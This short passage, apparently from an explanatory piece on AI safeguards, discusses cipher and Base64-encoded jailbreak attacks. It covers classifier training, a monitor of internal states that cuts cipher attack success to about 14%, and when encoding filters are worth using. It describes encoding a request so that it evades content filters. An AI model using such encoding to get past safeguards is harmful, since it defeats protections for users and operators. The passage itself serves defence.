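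Better classifiers may eventually catch the encoded attacks that now require an encoding filter. Anthropic already trains its classifiers to block attempts to set up a code. *TrajGuard* instead monitors the model's internal states while it generates a response. To answer a cipher, the model must decode the request, and the harmful meaning then shows up in those states. This monitoring reduced the average success rate of cipher attacks to about 14%.

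Until such methods are common, the value of an encoding filter depends on the service. An airline's customer-service chatbot has little reason to receive Base64, so it could ask the user to rephrase in plain language, and few users would be annoyed. A coding assistant often receives encoded text, so the sensible response to a flag is to decode the text and run the content classifier on the result.
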